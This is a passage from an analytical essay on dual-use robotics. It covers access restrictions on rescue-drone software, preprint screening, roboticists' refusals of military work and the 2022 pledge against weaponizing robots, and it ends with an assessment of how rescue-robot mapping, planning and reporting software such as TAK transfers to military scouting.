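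Some of these options suit exploration software better than others. The laboratory could release mapping for a single drone first and the coordination software later, but it would have trouble seeing how people used the first release. OpenAI, which Righetti and Boulanin cite for its staged release of GPT-2 to GPT-4, could watch how people used the later models because they ran on its own servers. A mapping package, however, runs on someone else's drone, perhaps with no internet connection. Geofencing is also weak in open code, because a user who can edit the program can remove the restriction.

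A University of Zurich team's racing drone beat its human rivals 60% of the time, according to Michigan Public (2023). The team published an outline of the algorithms but withheld the full source code to guard against misuse. Leonard Bauersfeld, a doctoral student on the team, said the drone worked only on the course it had trained on and crashed if a rival bumped it, so nobody could easily turn it into a military drone soon. An assessor who combined that low likelihood of misuse with high potential harm would get a 3, the score for which the matrix's key and cells are inconsistent. TU Delft, whose own drone has since defeated human champions, lists data and code for it among its 2026 publications. That suggests a more open policy towards very similar technology, although the listing does not show who may download the files.

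The Zurich group limits access to Agilicious, a software and hardware platform for fast drones. Halfacree, a technology journalist, reported that the team originally planned to release everything under a standard open-source licence. The University of Zurich's *License* now restricts the software to researchers approved by the university, for academic and non-commercial purposes. They may not share it without written permission, even with another research group at their own institution. The project's home page still describes the platform as "completely open-source".

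The licence does not cite misuse as a reason for its restrictions, and they would be a poor way to prevent it. A company building rescue drones could not use the software in its products, and a fire brigade could not use it when responding to an emergency. A university group with a defence contract might qualify, because the conditions cover commercial use but not military use. Anyone restricting access to exploration software for safety reasons would need to ask applicants how they plan to use it, as Righetti and Boulanin propose.

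### The roadmap

Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap has four parts: education, incentives, moderation and red lines. Teachers would discuss dual use and security in ordinary robotics courses, not only in a separate ethics class, for example while students design a robot for a particular job. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute where Boulanin works, has already worked with the UN's disarmament office to produce teaching material on responsible AI.

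Incentives could make risk assessment worth a researcher's time. Funders could require it, professional societies could supply checklists, and journals and conferences could review a serious assessment as a scientific contribution. Awards would be the easiest to introduce because they need little agreement between institutions.

Moderation is the most contentious part of the proposal. A professional society would sort robotics research into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk. Low-risk work would face no screening or gating, and medium-risk work would face some. High-risk work would need further precautions. Mainstream journals, conferences and repositories would not carry applications judged unacceptable. Clear rules would have to stop laboratories, companies or governments from using the system as an excuse to close their research. The proposal also includes documenting real cases of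 misuse.

Red lines would mark uses that roboticists reject outright. Several robot makers have already called for rules against arming general-purpose robots, but the authors consider such efforts too narrow. They concede that agreement will be difficult, because states have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 and remain deeply divided. Individual laboratories could start by writing their own limits into licences, and then withdraw access from violators, deny them updates or sue. All of this would be voluntary, in addition to any legal duties under export controls.

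There has been some progress on monitoring. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Responsible Research and Innovation in Robotics and Automation Committee* describes a body tasked with monitoring dual use and misuse and suggesting responses, from research practice to policy advocacy. That role falls far short of screening papers. Righetti chairs the committee, and the article suggests it could keep the record of misuse cases.

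Other roboticists have focused on the finished machine. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, from the Spanish AI research institute IIIA-CSIC, proposes that independent organisations verify robots before deployment. A rescue service could then learn whether its robots are dependable, but verification would not affect someone who downloads the code and builds their own robot.

### What biology's preprint servers do

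Biologists already have a form of screening for preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. At bioRxiv (2022), the main server for biology, staff first check that a manuscript is complete and within scope. A volunteer scientist then considers whether it is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. Doubtful cases go to the content team and sometimes to the founders or outside advisers. Screening usually takes 24 to 48 hours. About 5% of submissions don't meet the criteria, but this includes papers that are out of scope, so the share rejected over dual use must be smaller. At medRxiv (2022), bioRxiv's sister server for health research, clinicians and other health professionals do the second check.

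ArXiv, where roboticists post many of their papers, is one of three major servers that screen every submission, according to Smith and Sandbrink's *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022). Righetti and Boulanin therefore overstate its contrast with the biology servers when they write that it has no screening mechanisms. The three servers look for different things, and both biology servers explicitly check for biosecurity risks or dual-use research. A robotics version of this check could add a question to an existing process, though it would also need people qualified to answer it.

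Those people should expect complaints. Sever (2026), in *The Story behind the Science*, recalls that critics accused bioRxiv and medRxiv, which he co-founded, of gross irresponsibility for posting any COVID papers and of censorship for turning some away. As a useful middle option, the servers can tell authors that a paper would be "better after peer review". Smith and Sandbrink also want servers to coordinate. According to Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science*, if one server flagged a paper, the others could agree to wait for peer review before posting it. Otherwise a rejected author can just try the next server.

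Software could do the first sorting, but a recent trial in biology had mixed results. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints for terms from official lists of dangerous agents and techniques, and found 2,361 matches. They gave the 1,000 most recent to a language model, GPT-4.1, which flagged 232. If it flagged the rest at the same rate, the total would be about 550 papers, or 1% of the original set, which human reviewers could probably manage.

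But the model's assessments often varied between runs. The researchers ran each assessment three times and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Only 8 of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and the criterion for weaponisation details scored 0.40. Newer models may be more consistent. The first step would be harder in robotics, which has no agreed list of dangerous techniques. A search for "swarm" or "exploration" would catch much of the rescue literature.

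### Objections to screening and gating

Rescue researchers may worry that screening will delay their work. A two-day wait hardly matters for a paper that took a year to write, but it might matter for software, because developers often release fixes and a rescue team may need one during a disaster. Screeners could review only first releases and major new functions. They could also make exceptions in an emergency, as medRxiv did during the COVID pandemic. It had previously declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but it accepted studies of the COVID virus because knowledge about new variants had to spread quickly.

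A harder objection is that reviewers cannot foresee how people will use research. Righetti and Boulanin partly agree. They think navigation software for drones could obviously serve surveillance or strikes, but that the uses of fundamental work are often unclear. This is a good reason for not assessing theory papers and concentrating on mature software, whose uses are easier to foresee. The proposed record of real cases would also help, since reviewers could compare a new package with ones that people had misused.

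Restrictions may also favour rich and well-known laboratories. Smith and Sandbrink warn that judging applicants by their institution's track record may conflict with fair access, and note that researchers have criticised one controlled genetics database as needlessly difficult to use. A volunteer rescue group in a poor country could be the last to get access to restricted research, even if it needs that research most. Gatekeepers could publish their criteria, let established groups vouch for new ones and allow appeals. That would take money and staff, and Righetti and Boulanin do not say who would provide them.

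Hugging Face's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) rejects the emphasis on code altogether. It argues that governments should control physical goods instead, because code is easy to copy and motors, batteries and factories are not. It also argues that secrecy mostly handicaps the researchers and regulators who look for dangers. Hugging Face publishes open robotics software and so has an interest in the outcome, but the argument deserves an answer. The essay cites companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders they receive. Righetti and Boulanin cite the same industry as a model for restricting access to code, but the example fits Hugging Face's argument better because those companies control a physical product.

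Controls on hardware might work for expensive legged robots, which few companies make. But shops sell small drones to anyone, and a seller cannot tell from an order whether the buyer wants to film a wedding or scout a building. For cheap drones, the software that coordinates them as a team may be harder to get than the hardware, which gives some reason to restrict access to that software.

Gated code can still leak, and one leaked copy is enough to allow misuse. The University of Zurich can end an Agilicious licence without notice if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then destroy every copy. That will deter a professor who wants to keep working with the university, but probably not a militia. Righetti and Boulanin admit that self-imposed limits may lack the legal force to hold violators to account. Their better argument is that leaked software becomes outdated, and its makers can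 refuse to update it for people who misuse it.

This would hurt a small group without programmers much more than an army. Defence ministries can hire engineers to maintain a leaked package, or to rebuild it from the published papers that Righetti and Boulanin want to keep open. Gating might keep a drone package from criminals and militias for a while, but it does little for roboticists who object to any military use of their work.

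## The case for refusing military work

Roboticists who want no part in military work can refuse it in three main ways: by turning down military money, forbidding certain uses of what they sell or publish, or pressing their university to keep its research civilian. None of these rules out all military use. A professor who takes no defence grants may still publish mapping code that an army downloads, and a company that bans weapons on its robots may still sell the robots to an army.

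### Declining military money

Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist, began his career working on cognitive maps, a mind's or machine's representations of the space around it. In *Make Robots Not War*, a Village Voice article from around 2003, he recalls that the only agency interested in funding this research "wanted to build smart cruise missiles". He had already done two years of civilian service as a conscientious objector. He switched to artificial intelligence in medicine and continued to refuse military money.

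Kuipers prefers not to take military funding because he fears that it changes researchers in small steps. In his account, a researcher starts with a grant for harmless work. At renewal, when students depend on the money, the programme officer offers to fund the same research if the proposal uses a military example. An exploration researcher might change "collapsed mine" to "enemy tunnel" without changing the planner. The next renewal requires some military applications, and the one after that requires the researcher to visit commanders and persuade them that the work will help in the field. Kuipers says that after a decade or two, "you have become a different person".

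He says he saw this happen to several colleagues, but nobody seems to have counted how many researchers go this way and how many stop. Widder's *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) offers some support from the funders' side. It examines US defence department calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023 and concludes that even calls for "basic research" recruit academics into a war-fighting agenda, while the label lets them avoid awkward moral questions. The calls are good evidence of what the department wanted but weaker evidence of what it got, since some researchers may have added a military paragraph to their proposals and carried on as before.

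Kuipers would refuse a harmless military grant even if he could leave at the first renewal. He accepts that military agencies fund some virtuous research, but in remarks quoted by the Irish student newspaper Trinity News, he calls his refusal a testimony, which "has to be clear and visible to be useful". On this view, a roboticist should decline even a DARPA grant for finding trapped miners, because taking it would make the testimony less clear.

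Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who built a robot controlled by living rat neurons, is more concerned with responsibility. His father worked on a radar meant for mapping Venus, and the same technology later helped steer cruise missiles. Potter keeps a note on his wall, adapted from the philosopher John Passmore, about scientists who accept funds from a body such as the US navy's research office. According to the note, they are cheating if they know the work will be useless to the navy, and they share responsibility for the outcome if they know it will be useful. Declining the defence department's money prevents it from choosing Potter's research questions, but it can still read his papers.

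Refusing military funding can be expensive. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who also declines it, told The Village Voice that many more people in the field take it than refuse it. Steven Aftergood, a policy analyst, said that most researchers could not afford to rule out a whole funder. Refusal probably costs least in software, since a self-funded entrant won SubT's simulated contest.

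### A pledge about weapons

In October 2022, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Videos had recently shown people strapping guns to commercial robots, including some made by the signatories. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the text.

The companies promised not to weaponize their advanced mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They said they would review customers' intended applications "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They also asked governments to prohibit misuse and asked other roboticists to make similar pledges.

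The companies argue that arming these robots creates a new danger, because the robots are on sale to the public and can go where people live and work. They also argue that it would destroy public trust in machines they expect to do a lot of good. Neither argument depends on pacifism. The companies have a commercial interest in public trust, but this does not make the danger less real. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes a year of discussion with the other companies before they signed. Open Robotics is in an odd position because it cannot review the intentions of everyone who downloads its best-known product, the free Robot Operating System.

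The letter's promises concern only weapons, so they don't rule out most military work. The companies say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use for defence and law enforcement. An army could send a team of legged robots into a building to map the rooms and mark every person inside, and soldiers could then use the map to decide where to shoot. This would not break the pledge, because the robots themselves would carry no weapons.

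Boston Dynamics has written a similar rule into its contracts. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) void the warranty if a customer intentionally uses the robot to harm or intimidate anyone, as a weapon, or "to enable any weapon". A lawyer might argue that a robot finding targets for artillery enables a weapon, but the clause does not mention scouting or mapping. An army could also easily do without a warranty.

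Boston Dynamics has never objected to all uses of its robots by people in uniform. Robotics and Automation News' *Open letter* lists search and rescue and the inspection of unexploded bombs among the supported uses. US Army medics' work alongside Team RoboScout's Spots in the 2025 triage trial was well within the pledge. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security gave notice that it might buy Spot robots and accessories for $1 million to $2 million. TechSpot's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs could soon be working with ICE* (2026) connects the possible purchase with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In the 2022 letter, the companies warned that untrustworthy people could use robots to violate civil rights, but they made no promise about surveillance.

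A group of students who wrote search-and-rescue software for robot swarms warned that others could turn "search and rescue" into "search and attack", and decided not to program anything for the robots to do after finding a person. Their terms of use forbid harming the target, fitting the robots with tools designed for harm, and searching for anyone who explicitly does not wish to be found. The terms also require users to switch the system off at once if such a person objects.

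That covers scouting, at least in spirit, which the six companies did not try to do. But someone hiding from soldiers can't object without giving away where they are. Stopping once someone is found also withholds little from an army, since soldiers can act on the location themselves. The students admitted that they had built no technical obstacles to misuse, and a militia would have little reason to obey their licence terms, or any others.

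### Unitree's record

Most reports of armed robots from a signatory concern Unitree, a Chinese company that sells large numbers of cheap robot dogs. In May 2024, less than two years after the letter, Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots carrying assault rifles in joint exercises with Cambodia, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. The article also describes a military training exercise at a vocational college in Chongqing in July 2025, where Unitree machines carried rifles and rocket launchers. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Unitree launched its AS2-W robot only weeks after an armed version appeared in joint drills in Mongolia.

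China's army also wants robots that scout. In November 2024 it invited bids for robot dogs that would look for threats together and clear explosive hazards, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV (*Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. If Unitree supplied them, and they carried no weapons, the sale would have been compatible with the letter. Robot dogs have since spread through the forces facing India. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) uses official Chinese sources to document them, including an armed type, in all the major ground formations of the army's Western Theatre Command. This is evidence that the army uses such robots widely, but not that Unitree made them.

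Unitree said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. This may be true, because film of a rifle on a robot does not show who mounted it. If so, Unitree kept its promise not to arm robots itself. Whether it supported others in arming them depends on what it knew about its buyers, and it did not answer Reuters' questions about its work with the army. New Chinese rules on what companies may say about the military make an answer less likely. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, Unitree might break the law by disclosing what it knows.

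The promise to review customers is almost impossible to test. Unitree sells its consumer models on Amazon, and the phrase "when possible" could excuse it from checking any of those buyers. None of the six signatories seems to have formally withdrawn. Boston Dynamics still had its weapons clause in December 2025, and Unitree still calls itself a civilian company. Because the pledge has no inspections or penalties, a company can remain a signatory even when its robots are shown on television carrying rifles.

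### Keeping a university civilian

When a whole institution refuses military work, it decides for people who might have chosen differently. *Conflicted Intelligence* (2020), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives a reason for universities to refuse anyway: they train future generations and have great influence on society. A defence contract in a robotics laboratory affects not only the professor who signed it but also students who came to work on rescue robots.

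In Japan, the argument for refusing military work comes from the experience of the Second World War, when the government mobilised academics. Afterwards the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, vowed that they would not take part in military research. The council reconsidered the vow when the defence ministry began offering grants for dual-use research. An interim report, discussed in The Japan Times (2017), proposed that each university examine the purpose, method and application of such research on technical and ethical grounds. The council's final *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) kept the basic policy of the earlier vow, according to Univ Journal.

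The vow has lost much of its influence since then. Universities, technical colleges and research institutes made 123 applications for defence research funding in fiscal 2025, up from 44 the year before, according to Academic Jobs. In March 2026 the government adopted a five-year science plan that promotes dual-use research for the first time (Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026)). A strategy adopted that July would set up bases for defence-related research at universities. These would be separate buildings with tighter entrance security (The Asahi Shimbun's *Japanese government wants academics collaborating on defence research*). Opponents can reasonably object that researchers who work in them will find it harder to share their results.

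A June 2025 law turns the council from a state body into a special corporation, with auditors and evaluators appointed by the prime minister. Six former council presidents deplored the law and called on the prime minister to protect the council's independence, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025), part of the Communist Party's press.

Some German universities have adopted civil clauses, rules that limit their research to civilian purposes, much as Horizon Europe has done with its grants. A Bavarian law has banned these clauses at the state's universities since August 2024. Under the same law, universities should cooperate with the armed forces, and must do so whenever the state's science ministry finds it necessary for national security.

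An alliance of 200 plaintiffs, including the education union GEW, challenged the law and won in part. In March 2026 Bavaria's constitutional court struck down the compulsory cooperation because only the federal government may legislate on defence, but it left the general instruction to cooperate in place. GEW Bayern's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026) calls the ruling a major partial success, but the plaintiffs failed to overturn the ban on civil clauses. The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) explains that this part of the challenge was inadmissible because only a holder of the right to academic self-government could complain that the state had violated it. No university or faculty was among the plaintiffs, but one could still try to challenge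 the ban.

The judges also argued that the ban on civil clauses increases the freedom of individual scientists, because a university can no longer stop inventors from putting their own results to military use. Supporters of civil clauses need to answer this argument. The ban does not let the army take anyone's research without permission. A Bavarian roboticist can therefore still refuse military work, but cannot ask the university to impose that refusal on colleagues. This should be acceptable to anyone who thinks refusal is a matter of personal conscience, but probably not to someone who thinks of a university as a community with its own purpose.

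### What roboticists think

Surveys of roboticists on military work are few and old. In 2007, with funding from the US Army Research Office, Moshkina and Arkin surveyed volunteers online about robots in war for *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. Of the 430 people who gave usable answers, 234 said they had robotics research experience.

These 234 respondents rated whether it was acceptable to use soldiers or robots in six roles, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Reconnaissance was the most acceptable, with an average of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for direct combat and 2.7 for crowd control. They generally preferred a human soldier to an autonomous robot, but found the two equally acceptable for reconnaissance. The 2022 open letter, which does not mention scouting, would have suited most of them. Yet 67% thought that military robots would make it easier to start wars,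 and only 5% thought they would make it harder.

The sample probably underrepresents objectors. Many respondents who quit partway did so at the questions about roles, and Moshkina and Arkin suspect the subject made them uncomfortable. More than a quarter of the roboticists had military experience. The survey asked what was acceptable in war, not whether respondents would build the robot themselves.

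A later American survey did ask about people's own work, but its respondents were AI professionals in general. CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine* found them more willing to take defence department money for humanitarian projects than for battlefield ones, and more willing when the money was only for basic research. Only 24% viewed defence-funded work negatively, as cited in TU Delft's *Should We Prepare for War?* (2025). Kuipers and Widder would be uneasy about the preference for basic research, since they think the army draws people in by funding it. Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed many minds.

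### Objections

Critics say, usually correctly, that if one roboticist turns down a grant, another will take it. Even Potter expected the army to use his published work, and he refused because he did not want to take part in it. People who hope to slow an army down need many others to join them, or a skill that few others have. Several of the best-known makers of legged robots signed the open letter, but armies still found robots to arm.

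Others argue that people who refuse give up their influence. The physicist Peter Zimmerman opposed the US missile defence programme of the 1980s, but told The Village Voice that he advised friends to take its money and "do some useful physics with it". A roboticist inside a DARPA programme might persuade its managers to reward finding survivors. Kuipers replies that the funder has more influence on the researcher than the reverse. Both views rest on anecdotes. Someone could test them by following researchers through several grant renewals and recording how researchers and funders changed each other's plans.

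The objection about defence has been harder to dismiss since 2022. TU Delft's article credits the inventiveness of technical professionals with helping Ukraine to defend itself "in the face of overwhelming odds". If they had all refused, Ukraine would have been worse off. But this objection is difficult to reconcile with the claim that someone else always does the work, because a refusal weakens the defenders only if the person who refuses is hard to replace.

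Accepting military money does not guarantee that the research will help one's own side. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree based its most successful designs on research funded by the US Army and other military programmes. It cites a former US defence technology official and three leading researchers from the project. Civilian funding would not have prevented this if the researchers had published the same results, so this is a stronger argument against open publication than against army grants.

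Kuipers and Potter are pacifists, and their refusal does not depend on who started a war. Potter would rather see military funding spent on schools and diplomacy. But a roboticist who refuses because they distrust how their own government uses force would have to reconsider if another country invaded.

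## How much must change before a rescue team of robots can serve on a battlefield

A team of rescue robots has to map a place, choose where to look next, recognise what it finds, relay the data and report to people, and a team that scouts for an army has to do the same. Scouting robots could use some of the rescue software almost unchanged. The rest needs new work, mostly because someone at the site may be trying to stop the robots.

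| Job | What carries over | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Building a map without satellite navigation | Coping with an opponent who alters the scene |
| Choosing where to look | The rule that divides places among robots | Searching for people who move and hide, and staying unseen |
| Recognising objects | Detection software, after retraining | Telling fighters from civilians |
| Relaying data | Relays and working out of contact | Jamming, eavesdropping and captured equipment |
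| Reporting | Almost everything | Dealing with sightings that go out of date |

The amount of work needed to adapt a rescue robot for the battlefield affects the arguments about what roboticists should do. Joint development saves money only on the parts that rescuers and soldiers can share, and a laboratory that assesses its own software has to judge how much an army would still need to add. A group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, builds autonomy software for the defence department and the intelligence agencies, and its featured projects include robots that cross urban rubble to help responders reach victims. Rescue and military projects evidently need similar skills, although a robot might still need a lot of rebuilding to move from one use to the other.

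### Mapping

Mapping is one of the easiest jobs to transfer from rescue to the battlefield, because laser pulses reflect off walls the same way in both settings. SLAM also lets a robot keep navigating without satellite signals, which enemies commonly jam.

DARPA's RACER programme has developed this kind of independence for much larger uncrewed vehicles, which drive themselves across rough country. According to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*, the vehicles have learned to predict the terrain ahead, so they can go faster without detailed maps or continuous GPS. DARPA recommends them for soldiers who have to send robots into unfamiliar terrain quickly, and a relief convoy might want them after an earthquake for the same reason.

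A map that works for one team can still be useless to its neighbours. The SubT robots measured their positions from a gate at the course entrance. Before other units can use such a map, someone has to tie it to coordinates that everybody shares, and a small mistake at this step grows with distance:

sideways error = distance from the start × tan(error in direction)

A one-degree error in the map's orientation puts an object 500 metres from the start almost 9 metres from its true position, more than the 5 metres SubT allowed. Fire brigades that work with neighbouring brigades face the same problem, so work on shared coordinates would benefit rescuers too.

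On a battlefield, an opponent can deliberately obstruct, deceive or detect the robots, which rarely happens in rescue work. Soldiers can block a passage after a robot has mapped it, or hang up a sheet that a lidar registers as a wall. With a suitable sensor, they can also detect the light that a lidar emits. Ordinary cameras emit no light, but they work poorly in darkness and smoke.

### Choosing where to look

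A planner does the same arithmetic whatever its numbers stand for. A rescue team usually cares more about finding people than mapping walls, so its engineers might give each room a probability of containing a survivor, such as 30% for a canteen and 10% for a store room. The planner weighs these figures against travel, as it does with information gain at a frontier, and assigns the rooms to robots. If someone replaces the survivor map with a map of gas leaks, parked vehicles or soldiers, and the figures are the same, every robot will go to the same room as before. Nobody can restrict the assignment rule to rescue by rewriting it, because it contains nothing about rescue.

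It is harder to get the probabilities right and keep them up to date. Suppose that one person is in either of two rooms, with equal probability, and that a robot searching the right room notices the person 80% of the time. The robot searches room 1 and finds nobody. The chance that it missed someone there follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(person in room 1) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

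The probability for room 2 rises to 0.83, so the planner should send a robot there next. If the person is trapped, both probabilities stay the same until the robot arrives. But if the person can walk and has an even chance of changing rooms before then, both return to 0.5 and the first search is wasted. Someone who hears the robots coming can avoid them more often than by moving at random if they move into the room the robots have just left.

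A rescue team can stop exploring when no frontiers are left, but soldiers looking for an opponent have to keep checking places they have already searched. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a lot of military research, has demonstrated robots that patrol an area autonomously and assess battle damage. Rescuers sometimes need to recheck places too, because casualties can move. Some wandered about in the final of DARPA's Triage Challenge, though they were asking for help and had no reason to avoid the robots.

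In another part of its project, APL worked on keeping the robots hidden. Its planner treats visibility and difficult ground as costs on each stretch of a route, and a team of robots used it to reach an objective undetected. In terms of the earlier planning rule, this adds one more cost:

net gain = information gain − travel cost − cost of being seen

The change to the formula is small, but someone has to supply the new figure, which depends on where the opponents are watching from. Armies often send scouts to find that out. Rescue robots, by contrast, try to be noticed. RoboScout's four-legged robots carried loudspeakers to call out to casualties, and a noisy drone may prompt a trapped person to shout.

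The need to stay hidden can also change how the robots divide the work. Rescuers want every robot searching at once because that covers the ground fastest. An army may prefer to risk one robot and keep the others back, which a civilian planner would treat as wasted time because the waiting robots explore nothing.

A laboratory using Righetti and Boulanin's risk matrix could therefore underestimate the likelihood of misuse if it reasons only that it wrote its planner for rescue, because someone could easily replace the survivor map. It could also overestimate that likelihood by assuming that an army needs only a new map, when searching for people who hide takes further work.

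### Recognising what the robots find

The SubT robots looked for about ten kinds of object. To add a new kind, engineers collect pictures of it, retrain the detection software and test it. This is routine for vehicles, although camouflage and decoys make it harder. Army medics, who have already worked with RoboScout's robots, need hardly any change to the software because they look for wounded people, just as civilian rescuers do.

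Telling a fighter from a civilian is much harder, because the difference is often invisible. A person with a rifle may be a farmer or a police officer, and a fighter may have put the rifle down. Even software that was right most of the time would make many mistakes where civilians are in the majority. Take a building with 48 civilians and 2 fighters, and software that classifies 90% of each group correctly. On average it would flag 1.8 fighters and 4.8 civilians, so only 27% of the people it flagged would be fighters:

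1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 4.8) ≈ 0.27

Rescuers can tolerate many false alarms because a missed survivor may die, while a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes. An army that attacks because of a false alarm may kill someone. It therefore can't simply reuse a rescue team's settings, and it has to test the software on scenes with civilians.

Military trials have mostly tested easier tasks. At Fort Carson in Colorado in 2020, soldiers in two modified armoured vehicles controlled four armed robotic vehicles in live-fire exercises. After about a month, the general in charge of the project praised the robotic vehicles' "exceptional" ability to identify enemy positions but wanted more work on precision, according to the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*. These results are encouraging for finding opponents on a firing range, but they are little evidence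 of how the vehicles would perform on a street where people live.

### Relaying data

Unlike the rock and concrete that blocked radio at SubT, a jammer can move, and its operator can switch it on just when the robots have something to report. The SubT teams' way of coping with bad reception also helps against jamming, because a robot that can explore alone and bring its data back loses less than one that needs constant instructions.

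The U.S. Army's *Army demos advancements in robotics operations in subterranean environments* gives the goal as a team of robots that can complete an underground mission with badly degraded communications and minimal human supervision, which mine rescuers would also want. Engineers on the Army project turned its software into a common base for other programmes and began fitting it to four-legged robots.

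Other parts of the SubT approach would be dangerous in a war. A transmission can give away the sender's position, so the 25-bit message in the two-robot example might not be worth sending if an enemy were listening. The SubT robots also left relays behind. An opponent who picked one up could switch it off, read its traffic or try to send false reports through it. An army needs encryption and a way to block a stolen relay from the network. Rescue teams could use both against hackers, but they can manage with something simpler.

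Armies also have to expect that opponents will destroy some of the robots. Rescue teams lose robots too, but in a battle an opponent could target the one carrying the most data. At SubT, one of CoSTAR's robots walked up to another that had fallen and recovered its messages. In a battle, the second robot might walk into the same ambush. An army could have its robots send reports more often, which risks revealing their positions, or buy more robots and accept the losses.

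### How a report reaches a shared map

At SubT, the supervisor confirmed detections and sent them to DARPA for scoring. In an emergency or a battle, detections have to reach people who will act on them. They first go onto a common operating picture, a map of positions and hazards shared by all units. A battlefield management system then combines them with other reports and assigns tasks to forces. A fire brigade's incident commander does much the same when sending a crew to a marked building.

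The Team Awareness Kit (TAK), a family of map programs for phones and computers, shows how similar the rescue and battlefield uses are. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces TAK to efforts to prevent a repeat of a 2001 accident in Afghanistan. An American serviceman changed the batteries in his GPS device while calling in an air strike. The device then displayed his own position, which he passed on as the target. The bomb killed three American soldiers and five Afghan fighters and injured dozens of people, including Hamid Karzai, then the transitional leader of Afghanistan. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the first version of TAK for Android phones.

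*Improving Situation Awareness with the Android Team Awareness Kit (ATAK)*, a technical paper by the program's developers, Usbeck, Gillen and colleagues, starts with the positions of people and vehicles. Each phone shares its position with the others over whatever network is available. A drone can also send its position and the spot its camera is pointing at, and both appear on the map next to the live video.

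Anything that does not report its own position needs a marker on the map. Users tap the map or type in coordinates, choose a symbol and attach a photograph. A plugin, a small program that adds functions to TAK, can also add markers, and the other tools handle these like markers placed by a person. A robot team could therefore add its findings to the shared map through a plugin that turns each confirmed detection into a marker, and only the symbol and label would differ between a survivor and a gunman.

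The users then share the marker with selected people, their team or everyone on the network. Sending it to everyone is quick, but the sender can't tell who has received it, and photographs are too large to send this way. Phones can exchange data directly over many radio networks, but on mobile phone networks they usually have to connect through a server.

Users of the program can also point a suitable camera at a place on the map, so someone who doubts a report can take a second look. The information can then enter the army's own systems. The developers based their plugin interface on the one in Nett Warrior, the US Army's map and information system for leaders on foot, so that some plugins run unchanged in both.

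The TAK Product Center's *Mission Success Starts with TAK* explains that soldiers value the video because opponents "do not usually wear tracking devices". Trapped survivors don't wear them either, so someone else has to find both groups before they can appear as markers on the map.

The markers stay accurate longer in a rescue than on a battlefield. A person found under a collapsed beam an hour ago is probably still there, but where a robot saw a fighter in a doorway an hour ago, a child may be standing now. Military software has to show the age of each sighting clearly and remove old ones, and its users have to check before they act. The software changes are still a modest addition to a program that otherwise works for both rescuers and soldiers.

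### Civilian and military versions of TAK

AFRL's page *Tactical Assault Kit (TAK)* describes how special operations forces and other soldiers refined the program in combat zones before the laboratory adapted it for other agencies. Soldiers use the Tactical Assault Kit. Police forces, fire brigades and hurricane responders use the civilian version, the Team Awareness Kit, which AFRL can also license to companies and local governments.

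The TAK versions differ mainly in which functions they include and who may have them. The civilian version has no functions that US arms export rules control. A government version includes some of those functions, and a military version adds sensitive ones for American and foreign forces. A plugin for a foreign force needs guidance on whether it may be exported. The TAK Product Center then gives the plugin a key that matches that force's version.

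All versions of the Team Awareness Kit (TAK) include the shared map. The Colorado Center of Excellence's *Introduction to the Team Awareness Kit*, written by a state body that tests technology for firefighters, calls the civilian program "a demilitarized version". The civilian version's source code has been public since 2020, and the TAK Product Center's *AndroidTacticalAssaultKit-CIV* says the publishers hope outside programmers will improve it.

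Firefighters had good reasons to adopt TAK, a military tool. At the station they could look up satellite images of every wildfire in the country, but on the fire line most had only voice radios. TAK can show the outline of a fire and the position of each crew member. In 2022 the Colorado centre and the US Forest Service were developing a plugin that draws the edge of a small fire as a firefighter walks round it with a phone. The Department of Homeland Security credits TAK with helping to rescue more than 2,000 people in seven hurricanes.

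Ryan McLean, the director of the TAK Product Center, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the program suits both wildfires and air strikes because both require "friendly force identification and target correlation", or knowing where one's own people are and making sure everyone means the same spot on the ground. McLean promotes the program, so he has an interest in presenting it as versatile, but the fact that 250,000 people were using it by 2022 supports his claim.

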